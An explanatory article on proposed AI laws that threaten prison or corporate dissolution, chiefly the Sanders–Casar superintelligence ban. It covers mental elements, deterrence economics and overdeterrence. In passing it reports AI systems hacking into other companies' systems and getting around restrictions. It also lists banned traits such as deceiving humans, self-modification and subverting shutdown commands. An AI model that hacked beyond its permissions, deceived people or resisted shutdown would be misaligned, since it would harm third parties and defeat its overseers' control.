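# Prison and Forced Dissolution in AI Regulation: Severe Penalties under Unclear Rules

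## Penalties, intent and deterrence: the basic terms

Most AI laws now in force punish companies with fines. Some bills introduced in the United States in 2025 and 2026 would go much further, imprisoning individuals for many years or dissolving companies, in some cases before any regulator had written detailed rules. Supporters think that nothing milder will stop a company from building a dangerous system. Critics reply that people who cannot tell what the law prohibits will also give up work that it permits. The dispute borrows its terms from criminal law and the economics of deterrence, and a single case can illustrate most of them.

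Suppose a researcher at an AI company wants to build a tool that reads the logs of failed training runs (the long computations that produce models), finds the fault and proposes a repair. Engineers lose days to such faults, some of which are safety defects. A new law forbids anyone to develop a system with "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and the maximum penalty is 20 years in prison. A debugging tool surely speeds up research a little. The company's lawyer cannot tell her whether it does so "greatly", and the agency that could answer has not yet started operating.

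The researcher is invented, but the wording comes from the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. According to Reason's critical commentary, *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), it is the first of six precursor traits in the bill, which are capabilities the bill would ban because they "could lead to" superintelligence. Superintelligence here means roughly AI that outperforms people at most mental tasks. The missing agency also comes from the bill. In *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the journalist Stan (2026) reported that the bill's pause on advanced AI would start immediately and end only when a new department was staffed and had set clear rules.

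### What the state can impose, and who bears it

A sanction is any legal penalty. The mildest usually listed is the civil fine, which a company pays without a criminal conviction. Senator Josh Hawley's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would impose a civil fine of at least $1,000,000 for each day of violation, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*, a summary of the bill. Shareholders bear a fine first, because it lowers the value of their company. Managers may pass some of it on to customers through higher prices and to staff through smaller budgets, though how much they can pass on depends on the competition they face. The researcher in the example pays nothing unless her employer penalizes her for it.

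Economists like fines because they cost society almost nothing beyond the expense of collection. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) points out that the public gains what the offender loses. But nobody can pay more than they own. *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell 2005), a survey of the economic models, shows that a fine deters too little whenever the harm exceeds the offender's wealth. A firm with $50 million in assets that might cause $5 billion of damage is judgment-proof for nearly all of it, meaning that it could not pay however large a fine the law set.

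An injunction is a court order to stop doing something or to do it differently. The company pays nothing, but it loses the project and whatever the project would have earned. Anyone who defies the order is in contempt of court and may be fined or jailed. Losing a licence is a broader penalty. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, as Stan described it, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would eventually need a charter from the new department. A conglomerate that lost its charter could still sell advertising or cloud storage. For a company whose only product is an AI model, the loss would be almost the same as being shut down, and customers who had built software on that model would have to find another supplier.

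No employer or insurer can serve a prison term for the person convicted. Becker noted that people who could earn more outside generally lose more from a sentence of a given length, which makes prison an unusually heavy threat to well-paid AI researchers. The public also pays for guards, food and buildings, and gets no revenue in return. Who in or around a company risks prison depends on which acts the statute prohibits. The Sanders and Casar bill would forbid people to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with a precursor trait, so it could apply to an engineer, an investor and the executive who approved the release.

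Dissolution ends a company's legal existence by order of the state. Senator Sanders's office calls this the "corporate death penalty" in its *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* and reserves it for entities, while people face up to 20 years in prison. Shareholders lose whatever the company was worth beyond the sale price of its parts. Staff lose their jobs and customers lose the service, though many of them had no say in the offence and did not know about it. The managers who made the decision lose their posts and their shares, but they stay free, keep their other savings and may be working for a competitor within months. Dissolution alone may therefore threaten them less than its nickname suggests.

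### The ladder of mental elements

For most serious crimes, a prosecutor has to prove both an act and a state of mind, known as the mental element or mens rea. The *Model Penal Code*, a template that the American Law Institute published in 1962 and that many states have drawn on, defines four such states of mind. Federal statutes do not follow it consistently, but its definitions are a good place to start. Suppose the debugging tool turns out to be far more capable than it looked and can run AI research by itself. Whether the researcher has committed a crime depends on which state of mind the law requires.

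Under strict liability she is guilty even if she ran every existing test and found no problems. A negligence rule requires the prosecutor to show that she should have seen the risk, perhaps because teams in her field routinely check what such a tool does when left running overnight and she never did. The Code requires a gross deviation from what a reasonable person would have noticed, so ordinary carelessness would not be enough.

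Recklessness requires that she saw the risk. Suppose a colleague showed her a log in which the tool, unprompted, had designed and launched a new experiment, and she carried on as before. The Code's test is whether she consciously disregarded a "substantial and unjustifiable risk", given the nature and purpose of what she was doing. A safety purpose might therefore count in her favour, but this is not guaranteed. Knowledge is the next level up. It would apply if she had watched the tool run experiments from start to finish for a week and knew what it could do, even if she wanted it only for debugging. Being aware of a high probability that a fact is true is enough for knowledge, unless she actually believes it is false. Intent, which the Code calls purpose, is the highest level. It would apply if she set out to automate AI research and the debugging was a cover story or a first step.

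Proof of a more culpable mental state always satisfies a requirement for a less culpable one, so lowering the requirement lets the state convict more people. If a statute does not specify a mental state, recklessness is enough under the Code's default rule. The criminal penalties in the Sanders and Casar bill also cover reckless violations, as Reason observed.

Strict liability is rare where the penalty is prison. Polinsky and Shavell cite a bar that serves alcohol to minors as one exception, and their model explains why there are few. Prison is costly to impose, so the best threat is one that never has to be carried out. If the law punishes only people who fall below a properly chosen standard, and the sentence is severe enough, everyone meets the standard, nobody is imprisoned and worthwhile activity continues. This result assumes that everyone knows where the standard lies, so it no longer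 follows for the researcher, who does not know.

A stricter mental element helps her less than one might expect, because it concerns facts and not law. Suppose she has measured the tool, knows that it makes research 30 percent faster, and honestly thinks that 30 percent is not "greatly". If a court later decides that it is, she had the required knowledge all along on the *Model Penal Code*'s approach, because she knew the facts and a mistake about what the law means is normally no defence. The Code makes an exception for people who reasonably rely on an official statement of the law, such as a statute, court decision, grant of permission or interpretation by the responsible agency, but the defendant has to prove that reliance. A letter from the company's own lawyer does not qualify, and no agency interpretation is available if the agency does not exist yet.

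### The expected sanction

Becker's contribution was to treat the decision to break a law like any other choice. In Becker's account a person commits an offence if the expected benefit exceeds what she could get by spending her time and resources elsewhere. For someone who is neutral about risk this reduces to a short condition. Let b be her private benefit from the project, beyond what she would gain from her next-best project. Let p be the probability of punishment, and let S be the size of the sanction, expressed as a sum of money she would find equally bad. If she goes ahead, she gets b with probability 1 − p, and b − S with probability p. Her expected gain is

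(1 − p)b + p(b − S) = b − pS,

so she acts when b > pS. The product pS is the expected sanction.

In the debugging tool example, the researcher values the project at $200,000 (b) in bonus, reputation and interest. She thinks a conviction would bring a prison term she would pay $10 million (S) to avoid. If she puts the probability of punishment at 1 percent, the expected sanction is $100,000 and she goes ahead. At 3 percent, it is $300,000 and she drops the project. The break-even probability is b/S, or 2 percent. With a sanction this large, even a small probability of punishment can deter her, and few people can tell a 1 percent risk from a 3 percent one.

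Her calculation leaves out most of the tool's benefit to others. Suppose the tool would save AI developers $5 million in wasted computing. She would receive a small part of that but serve the whole sentence. If her company expected to earn $2 million from the tool and faced the same 3 percent chance of a $10 million fine, its expected fine would be $300,000, so it would build the tool. The same expected sanction would deter the employee but not the company, because the company collects more of the benefit.

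In the formula, doubling the probability p has the same effect as doubling the severity S. Becker saw that this could tempt a state to save money by catching few people and punishing them severely, since detection takes police, judges and juries, whereas a bigger fine costs little more to impose than a small one. But the two are equivalent only for people who are neutral about risk. People who enjoy risk respond more to the probability, and people who dislike it respond more to the severity. Becker cited studies of seven felonies, including robbery and car theft, in which probability usually had the larger effect. It is doubtful that this carries over to salaried professionals. A researcher with a mortgage and a good career probably dislikes risk, in which case the length of the sentence would deter her more than the formula implies.

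It is unclear how far people actually calculate like this. In a paper on deterrence, the research firm NSI (2024) cited a 1993 study of drug laws by Robert MacCoun, in which differences in how people estimated the risk explained about 5 percent of the variation in drug use. The paper concluded that deterrence works, but less well than the public and policymakers tend to believe. Drug users are a poor stand-in for companies, which have legal departments to make this sort of estimate. Still, the finding is a reason to trust b > pS more for the direction of people's response than for its size.

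### Three things the researcher does not know

Her 3 percent combines several kinds of uncertainty. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, criticised models in Becker's tradition for doing the same, and used driving examples to distinguish the kinds. Legal uncertainty is doubt about what a rule means. A speed limit of 60 miles per hour leaves little of it, while a word such as "significant" leaves a great deal. Factual uncertainty remains even when the rule is clear, because a radar gun can err. Detection uncertainty arises because not every speeding driver gets a ticket.

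For the debugging tool, the legal doubt is whether "greatly accelerate" covers a 30 percent gain. The factual doubt is whether experts will measure the tool's effect correctly, which is hard when the same system performs differently with different users and instructions. The third doubt is whether the state will notice the project and choose to prosecute. Suppose she puts the chance of prosecution at 10 percent, the chance that a court would then read the rule to cover her tool at 50 percent, and the chance that it would also find the facts against her at 60 percent. Multiplying these gives the 3 percent.

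Splitting the figure shows how a clearer rule would change it. If an official definition plainly excluded debugging tools, the middle number might fall to 2 percent, cutting her expected sanction from $300,000 to $12,000. If it plainly included them, the number would rise to 100 percent and the expected sanction would double to $600,000. A clearer rule therefore lowers the threat to permitted projects and raises it for forbidden ones, whereas having fewer prosecutors would lower it for both.

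Baker and Raskolnikov add a fourth kind of doubt, about the size of the sanction. For example, 20 years is a maximum, and a judge might impose two. In their model, neither this doubt nor doubt about detection makes risk-neutral people worse off, as long as the average sanction and the average chance of detection stay the same. Legal and factual doubt do make them worse off if enforcers pursue the most flagrant cases or if penalties rise with the seriousness of the breach.

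### Overdeterrence

Overdeterrence is the loss of lawful or socially useful conduct because people fear punishment for it. It is easy to confuse with a ban that works, since people abandon projects in both cases. If a company gives up a system that plainly automates AI research, that is what the law's sponsors wanted. A critic may think the ban is foolish, but that is an objection to the ban itself. If a researcher gives up a log reader that a court would have found lawful, that is overdeterrence, because a useful tool is lost and the sponsors gain nothing.

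For ordinary harms, economists' benchmark is a fine equal to the harm. Polinsky and Shavell imagine a firm that can dump a pollutant or pay to haul it away. If the fine equals the harm, the firm dumps only when hauling would cost more than the damage. If the fine is much higher, the firm hauls the pollutant away even when that costs more than the damage, which economists call overdeterrence. Under a flat prohibition, the legislature has instead decided that no private gain is large enough to justify the act. The waste under such a law comes mostly from deterring permitted projects that resemble the forbidden ones.

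People may also fear more than the statutory penalty. Bierschbach and Stein, in *Overenforcement*, count everything a violator suffers, whether or not the law imposes it, and argue that the total can exceed the best level for deterrence. A researcher whom prosecutors investigate but never charge may still lose her job and spend a large sum on legal fees.

Some cases will stay in dispute however carefully one defines overdeterrence. Reason magazine noted that the sponsors of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act described today's models as able to automate AI research, and concluded that the bill would outlaw systems already in use. Someone who wants a general halt to advanced AI would call that the intended effect. A critic who thinks the ban should reach only superintelligence would count the same systems as useful work lost, and so would find much more overdeterrence in the same law.

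## What the AI bills would punish with prison or dissolution

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3, 2026, and it was introduced in the Senate on September 23 as S. 5493. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, ban systems with precursor traits and temporarily pause advanced AI. Each prohibition has its own definition, so a company could break one and comply with the others. The bill would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to license the work that remained legal.

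Sanders's bill is unlikely to become law soon. The Associated Press reporter Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, gave it little chance in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

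### Two definitions of superintelligence

A system needs to meet only one of the bill's two definitions. According to Stan, the first covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and the second covers a system that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The summary that Sanders and Casar released on September 3 set a lower threshold. A system would have qualified if its capabilities could "match or exceed" those of humans across "a broad range" of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. A model could, for example, beat people at 40 percent of cognitive tasks, tie with them at 30 percent and lose at the rest. It would match or exceed them at 70 percent, which is surely a broad range, but beat them at fewer than half. The September 3 wording would ban this model, but the introduced wording, as Stan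 reports it, would not.

The wording about easy modification would have mattered most to developers who publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Other people can retrain published weights, so a developer might have broken the law because of what someone else could do with its model. Stan doesn't mention any such wording in the introduced bill.

The second definition changed too. On September 3 it covered disempowering humanity "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". Undermining a government is far easier than disempowering humanity, so a system that was only good at breaking into federal computers might have counted. The sponsors do not seem to have settled on a test by then. A press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office that day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, described the target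 as AI that would "surpass human intelligence", which leaves out systems that only match it.

Even under the narrower wording, human performance could mean that of an average adult or of the best specialist in each field. It is also unclear how to count tasks, and so what "most" of them means. The software blogger Ganglani (2026) argued in *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that no system on the market met the definition, partly because the best language models fail at tasks a competent intern can handle. That is weak evidence, since a system can fail at some tasks and still beat people at most of them.

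Ganglani's point about the second definition is better. A narrow system that could design a pathogen might meet it without being generally intelligent. But no laboratory can directly test whether a system could destroy humanity, so a prosecutor would have to argue from narrower results, such as tests of hacking skill or biological knowledge.

### The precursor traits

The precursor ban is broader because it covers systems that nobody thinks are superintelligent, as long as they have one of the listed traits. The first trait is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and development, which troubled the researcher with the debugging tool. According to Reason, the list also includes getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds three more: the capacity to "uplift" (give real help with) the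 design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. The sixth may be the ability to subvert shutdown commands, which the September 3 press release singled out as dangerous.

Some of these are much easier to apply than others. Weapons uplift is hard to measure, but it is clear what the tests should look for. Deception is a looser term. Almost any chatbot can bluff in a card game or play a liar in a story, so a literal reader could say that it has the capacity to deceive humans. Self-modification comes in degrees. Ganglani gave the example of automated hyperparameter search, in which software tries different settings for a training run and keeps the best ones. Developers have used this weak form of self-improvement for years.

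What the bill would punish also depends on how a court would read "could lead to", the words before its list of six traits. If the list is complete, those words only explain why the traits are on it, and a lawyer can check a system against the six. If the traits are only examples, "could lead to" is itself the test, and almost any advance might fail it, since better long-term memory or a cheaper way of training models could lead to superintelligence. The bill mentions recursive self-improvement (AI that repeatedly designs better AI) once, but this does not clarify the test, because Reason found no definition of the term.

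The prohibited acts are also broad. As Stan describes it, the ban on superintelligence covers building and deploying it. The precursor ban also covers possession and funding, and it applies to deployment inside a company as well as to the public. A university laboratory that had downloaded a capable model would possess it even if nobody had run it for months. Covering internal deployment matters because AI companies use their strongest models in-house, sometimes long before they sell them. The shorter list of acts for superintelligence makes little practical difference, since any superintelligent system would almost certainly have at least one precursor trait and so fall under the precursor ban too.

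### Testing today's models against the first trait

Anthropic's Claude models make a good test case because METR, an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has estimated how much AI speeds up the company's research. According to Reason, METR estimated in a November 5, 2026 assessment that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development.

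If the earlier pace was 1, the new pace is 2. If AI caused more than half of the increase, the pace without it would have been below 1.5, so AI raised the pace by at least a third (2 divided by 1.5 is 1.33). If AI caused the whole increase, it doubled the pace. This range assumes that the causes simply add up, and it ignores any help that AI already gave in the earlier period. The 30 percent figure for the researcher's debugging tool is just below the range.

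Most people would probably say that a doubling counts as "greatly" but hesitate over an increase of a third. METR's estimate also concerns a whole company, while the bill concerns a system. Claude speeds up research at Anthropic in combination with the company's staff, computers and private tools. A hospital that uses the same model to draft letters doesn't speed up AI research. But the bill's trait is a capacity, so the hospital's use of the model is irrelevant, and on a literal reading the hospital would be deploying a prohibited system.

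The word "automate" may settle the matter sooner because, as Reason pointed out, "greatly" does not apply to it. The *Technical primer* published in November 2026 by the AI Security Institute, a British government body, uses "AI R&D automation" for the growing delegation of research work to AI. It reserves "recursive self-improvement" for full automation, with no human intervention. Claude already automates AI research in the first sense. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Anthropic reported that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26 percent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier.

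A defence lawyer would answer that the bill refers to automating "the process" of AI research, meaning all of it. The AI Security Institute observed that people still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. If the whole process must run without people, 26 percent is far from enough, and 90 percent might not be enough either.

In their press release on the bill, the sponsors took the broader reading and described today's models as able to "automate research to build smarter AI". A prosecutor could cite that release, though no court would have to follow it. The sponsors also said that today's models can get around restrictions to hack into computers, which is a separate trait, and noted in an earlier release that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all acknowledged cases of their AI hacking into other companies' systems. Clearing Claude of the first trait would therefore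 not be enough to make it legal. Today's leading models probably have at least one precursor trait, and they avoid the first only if both "automate" and "greatly" are read narrowly.

### The pause and the charter

The pause has a much sharper boundary. It applies to "advanced AI systems", which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines, according to Stan, as systems trained on 10²⁵ or more operations. An operation is one elementary calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. For a typical language model, engineers estimate the total from the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on):

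operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Using 17 trillion tokens raises the total to about 1.02 × 10²⁵, which is over it. The larger run would take about a month on 10,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second.

A developer can do this calculation before spending any money on training, so there is little legal uncertainty. Some questions remain, such as whether to count the computing used to generate the training data. The threshold measures size, which is only a rough guide to danger. Staying below it would not exempt a model from the precursor ban, which, as Reason describes it, covers any system with a listed trait.

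The pause would last until the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, which could take years. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, the bureau opened a year later, and it issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013. Few agencies ever fill all their posts, so "fully staffed" is an odd condition. A president who disliked the law could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, whereas neglecting an agency usually helps the companies it regulates.

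After the pause, companies could build or sell advanced AI only with the charter described earlier. Roll Call reported that they would also have to submit plans to the department before development and get its final approval before public deployment. The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence that was built.

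It is unclear what a charter would permit, since nothing in these accounts suggests that it would lift the precursor ban. Any model a chartered company trained with more than 10²⁵ operations would still have to be unable to greatly accelerate AI research, help much with hacking, deceive people or modify itself. A specialised medical model might pass, and Casar has said he is excited about medical breakthroughs. A general-purpose model that writes good code probably would not, unless the department interpreted the banned traits narrowly or found a reliable way to remove them.

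The power to supervise removal suggests that the sponsors expect some companies to repair a system instead of facing prosecution. But nobody could supervise repairs until the department existed. A company that found a precursor trait in its model the day after the law took effect could delete the model or try to remove the trait on its own, but no official could confirm that the removal had worked.

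### Who faces prison, and how a company would end

The penalties in the sponsors' September 3 summary apply to any person or entity that "attempts to violate or circumvent" the pauses and prohibitions, so a project could be a crime even if it fails. Splitting one large training run into two that each stay under 10²⁵ operations could presumably be a crime too. The sponsors compare the 20-year maximum prison term for individuals to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Cappelletti reported that this term would apply in some cases, so lesser violations may carry shorter ones. Ganglani took the clause to cover responsible executives and, in principle, the researchers who build the systems.

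Because recklessness is enough, a prosecutor would not have to show that anyone wanted to build a forbidden system. This lower requirement may make little difference for the precursor ban, because Anthropic itself reported the 26 percent figure and its managers could hardly deny knowing that Claude does AI research. They could only dispute whether that counts as automating the process, and a mistake on that point would normally excuse neither them nor the researcher with the debugging tool.

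Recklessness matters more for the ban on superintelligence, because nobody knows exactly what a large training run will produce. Suppose a head of research approves a run despite an internal forecast of a 5 percent chance that it will produce a system that outperforms people at most tasks. If the result is superintelligent, she did not intend that or know it would happen, but she consciously took the risk. A jury could well decide that 5 percent was a substantial risk when so much was at stake. If the run produces an ordinary system, it is less clear that she has committed a crime under the ban. A criminal attempt usually requires intent, so a bill that punishes both attempts and recklessness needs to spell out how the two combine.

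Ganglani described the "corporate death penalty" as dissolution by a court and called it the maximum sanction for companies, which implies that a judge could choose a milder one. Dissolution might require a criminal conviction first, or the government might be able to sue for it under the lower standard of proof in civil cases. Most American companies are formed under state law, often Delaware's, and the September 3 summary does not explain how a federal order would dissolve them or what would happen to a parent company that had kept its AI work in a subsidiary.

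A company's exposure also depends on whose state of mind counts as its own. Under ordinary federal doctrine, a company is criminally liable for what its employees do within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit. If the bill follows that doctrine, one reckless team could expose a company with thousands of employees to dissolution.

### What the state could punish before any rules exist

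Stan describes only the pause as immediate, but the two bans would presumably start on the same day, because federal laws take effect when the president signs them unless they name another date. The table lists what would then be punishable.

| Conduct | Where the legal line comes from | Punishable before the department issues rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Developing or deploying superintelligence | The bill's two definitions | Yes |
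| Developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with a precursor trait | The six traits and the words "could lead to" | Yes |
| Developing an advanced AI system during the pause | The threshold of 10²⁵ operations | Yes, and only until the department is staffed and has rules |
| Building or selling advanced AI without a charter | The charter requirement and the department's rules | No, because nobody could yet issue a charter |
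| Deploying advanced AI to the public without approval | The department's review process | No, though the pause would already block new systems |

The complaint about severe penalties under unclear rules is therefore strongest against the precursor ban, under which people could go to prison for misjudging words such as "greatly" before any official had interpreted them. It is weaker against the pause, which is equally severe and immediate but depends on a number that developers can calculate. The superintelligence ban falls in between, because its wording is vague but most ordinary projects are far from violating it. A later section covers the constitutional question of how far courts would narrow the vague parts.

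### Narrower and older proposals

Casar has since suggested a smaller bill. On November 6, 2026, the day after METR's assessment, he posted "Ban RSI" (recursive self-improvement) on X. In a podcast interview released on November 11, he called a "skinny bill" on the subject a priority for the new Congress and thought it might attract some Republicans, according to Reason. Asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. He has not publicly proposed a penalty or a mental element for the ban.

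The skinny bill's effect would depend almost entirely on the definition. If Casar copied the first precursor trait, the same doubts about "automate" and "greatly" would apply, and the bill might outlaw Claude. If he used the AI Security Institute's definition of recursive self-improvement, which requires that no human intervenes, the bill would outlaw nothing that now exists. A company could perhaps stay legal for a long time by having one person press a button during the process. A workable bill would need a threshold between the two, such as a limit on how much research AI may do without human review, and someone would have to measure how much it does.

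In Britain, supporters of the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill want to ban the development of superintelligent AI. The law firm Pinsent Masons quoted a politician warning colleagues of "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" that could seize control of critical infrastructure. The campaign group ControlAI is working with legislators in other countries on similar bans. The British bill was still a proposal in September, when *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) grouped it with the American one.

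As introduced for the 2026 session, Tennessee's SB 1493 and its companion bill, HB 1455, would make it a felony to knowingly train an AI system to behave in certain ways with users, such as encouraging suicide, providing emotional support through open-ended conversation, or acting as a companion. The offence would be a Class A felony, the most serious class in the state apart from first-degree murder, and a first offender would face 15 to 25 years in prison.

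The Tennessee bill is harsher than the federal bill in two ways. Its sentencing range starts at 15 years, whereas the 20 years in the Sanders and Casar bill is a maximum. It also covers much more common conduct. Companies train general-purpose chatbots to respond kindly to people who are grieving, and a prosecutor could call that emotional support. The knowledge requirement would protect a developer whose model unexpectedly became a companion, but it would do little for one that deliberately trained its model to be warm and did not think the law covered that.

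Senator Hawley's S. 321, the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025, would prohibit imports and exports of AI technology between the United States and China, along with joint research and some investment. Its criminal penalties come from existing export-control law, which allows up to 20 years in prison for individuals who act willfully. Courts usually take "willfully" to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful. That would protect someone who honestly misread the statute more than a standard of recklessness or ordinary knowledge would. Under the willfulness standard, people who downloaded the Chinese model DeepSeek could go to prison, as press coverage in early 2025 warned, only if a prosecutor proved that they knew they were breaking the law.

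In 2024, the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, offered legislators a model bill that took another approach. The bill would create a federal agency to issue permits for the most powerful systems and enforce the permits through civil and criminal liability. Under a permit system, a developer who is unsure about the law can find out by applying, but must wait for an answer.

The three bills with defined prison terms compare as follows.

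| Bill | Main conduct covered | Mental element | Prison term | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) | Superintelligence, precursor traits, advanced AI during the pause | Recklessness is enough | Up to 20 years | Introduced September 2026 |
| Tennessee SB 1493/HB 1455, as introduced | Training chatbots for companionship, emotional support or encouraging suicide | Knowledge | 15 to 25 years for a first offender | Introduced for the 2026 session |
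| Hawley's S. 321 | AI trade, research and investment involving China | Willfulness | Up to 20 years | Introduced January 2025 |

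## The case for prison and dissolution

Supporters of the harshest AI bills mainly cite the size of the possible harm. In September 2026 Sanders told reporters that AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, according to Roll Call. He said it is irresponsible to let the industry's leaders make their products more advanced if they admit they are losing control. The sponsors' main evidence is the hacking incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged in 2026.

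The sponsors also think milder methods have failed. All three companies had promised to stop or delay development if their models became too capable for their safeguards, and the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders complained that none had taken meaningful steps to keep that promise. This is a little unfair to OpenAI, which slowed the release of its Astra model in early August, according to Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026). But the delay was short, and OpenAI released Astra on September 3, the day Sanders announced his bill, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Casar and dozens of other lawmakers had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents, and he said executives failed to answer most of his questions, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. He told reporters that letting companies make voluntary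 commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry".

Several people who work at AI companies endorsed the bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quoted Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thought that superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly and that nobody should gamble on it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, expected the current path to end most probably in "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Both were defending the ban, and neither quotation mentions prison. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies have asked the US to support an international effort to pace development, a milder request that does not imply support for 20-year sentences.

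In Britain, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced ControlAI's bill as a private member's bill. Pinsent Masons noted that such bills rarely become law. Sobel emphasizes national security more than Sanders does. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, he argued that nobody would control a superintelligent system built with methods like today's, so it would endanger the country that built it as much as any other. He has also said that the harm could rival a nuclear strike, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

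The penalties for individuals in ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* go beyond the American ones. Developing superintelligence or intentionally automating AI research could bring life imprisonment. A company would face a fine of up to £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The court would also have to confiscate the models, code and hardware involved and normally order their destruction. The draft doesn't mention dissolution, but an AI company that lost all of those assets might have little of its business left.

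### Harms larger than any company

The economic case for going beyond fines is that a judgment-proof company, one that cannot pay in full for the harm it might cause, has too little reason to be careful. Even a very large fine may not deter it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gave the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets, which might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

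His model can be put in two lines. Let x be what a company spends on care, q(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as x rises, H the harm and A the company's assets. Society does best if the company minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + q(x)H.

A risk-neutral company that can lose only its assets will instead minimise

x + q(x)A.

Suppose a company worth $100 billion is about to release a system that has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $1 billion, even if it is certain to lose every lawsuit. A $2 billion safety programme would halve the probability of the disaster. That would reduce the expected harm to the public by $50 billion but save the company only $0.5 billion, so the company doesn't pay for it. If the release would earn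 $5 billion, the company goes ahead. A fine imposed after the disaster would have to exceed $500 billion to deter the release, but the state could collect only $100 billion.

The usual remedies do not work for harms this large. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, analysed two of them and warned that they can keep people with few assets out of an activity. For a $10 trillion harm, they would in effect ban practically everyone, because no company has that much in assets and no insurer could cover it.

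Prison can deter people who have no money left to lose. Shavell (1985), in *Criminal Law and the Optimal Use of Nonmonetary Sanctions as a Deterrent*, argued that nonmonetary sanctions such as prison make sense when the fine needed to deter someone exceeds what they own. This is more likely when the offender has a lot to gain or a good chance of escaping punishment. Otherwise, the state should raise the fine and shorten the sentence, which deters the same number of people at a lower cost. By that standard, ControlAI's draft is odd because it caps the fine at a tenth of turnover but allows life imprisonment, though the two penalties apply to different people.

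The same reasoning supports dissolution much less strongly. When a court dissolves a company worth $100 billion, the shareholders lose at most $100 billion. A fine could take as much, so the threat of dissolution gives them no extra reason to be careful. Dissolution stops the company from trying again, although its engineers could regroup elsewhere.

### Coffee's deterrence trap and fines as a price

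A ban also lets the state punish a company for building a forbidden system before the system has harmed anyone. The fine then only has to exceed the company's gain divided by the probability of punishment, rather than match the harm.

Even that may be more than the company can pay, as the law professor John Coffee argued in *No Soul to Damn: No Body to Kick* (1981). He imagined a company with $10 million that could gain $1 million from a crime. If the chance of being caught is 8 percent, the fine has to exceed $12.5 million to deter the crime, and the company doesn't have that much. Coffee called this the deterrence trap. For a company worth $100 billion, the largest possible expected fine is $100 billion times the probability of punishment. If that probability is 5 percent, fines can deter only projects worth less than $5 billion to the company. At 50 percent, the limit rises to $50 billion.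 So the trap matters when detection is poor or the potential gain is enormous, and companies are already spending tens of billions of dollars in pursuit of the gains from AI.

Coffee proposed a gentler penalty than dissolution, in which a convicted company would hand over newly issued shares. He worried that huge fines hurt workers and creditors who had done nothing wrong. Under his proposal, the company's owners would bear the loss and the business would carry on.

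The weakness of smaller fines is that managers can treat them as a business expense. Senator Hawley's bill sets a minimum fine of $1 million a day. At that rate, a company worth $100 billion would pay $365 million for a full year of violations, less than 0.4 percent of its value. A court could impose more, but a company that expected the minimum might budget for it.

There is some evidence that people treat fines as prices. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, six of which began fining parents who collected their children late. Late pick-ups at those six roughly doubled and stayed high after the fines ended. The fines were tiny and the people paying them were parents, so the study is a reason to doubt small fines but doesn't show how companies would respond to ruinous ones.

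### Harm that nobody can repair

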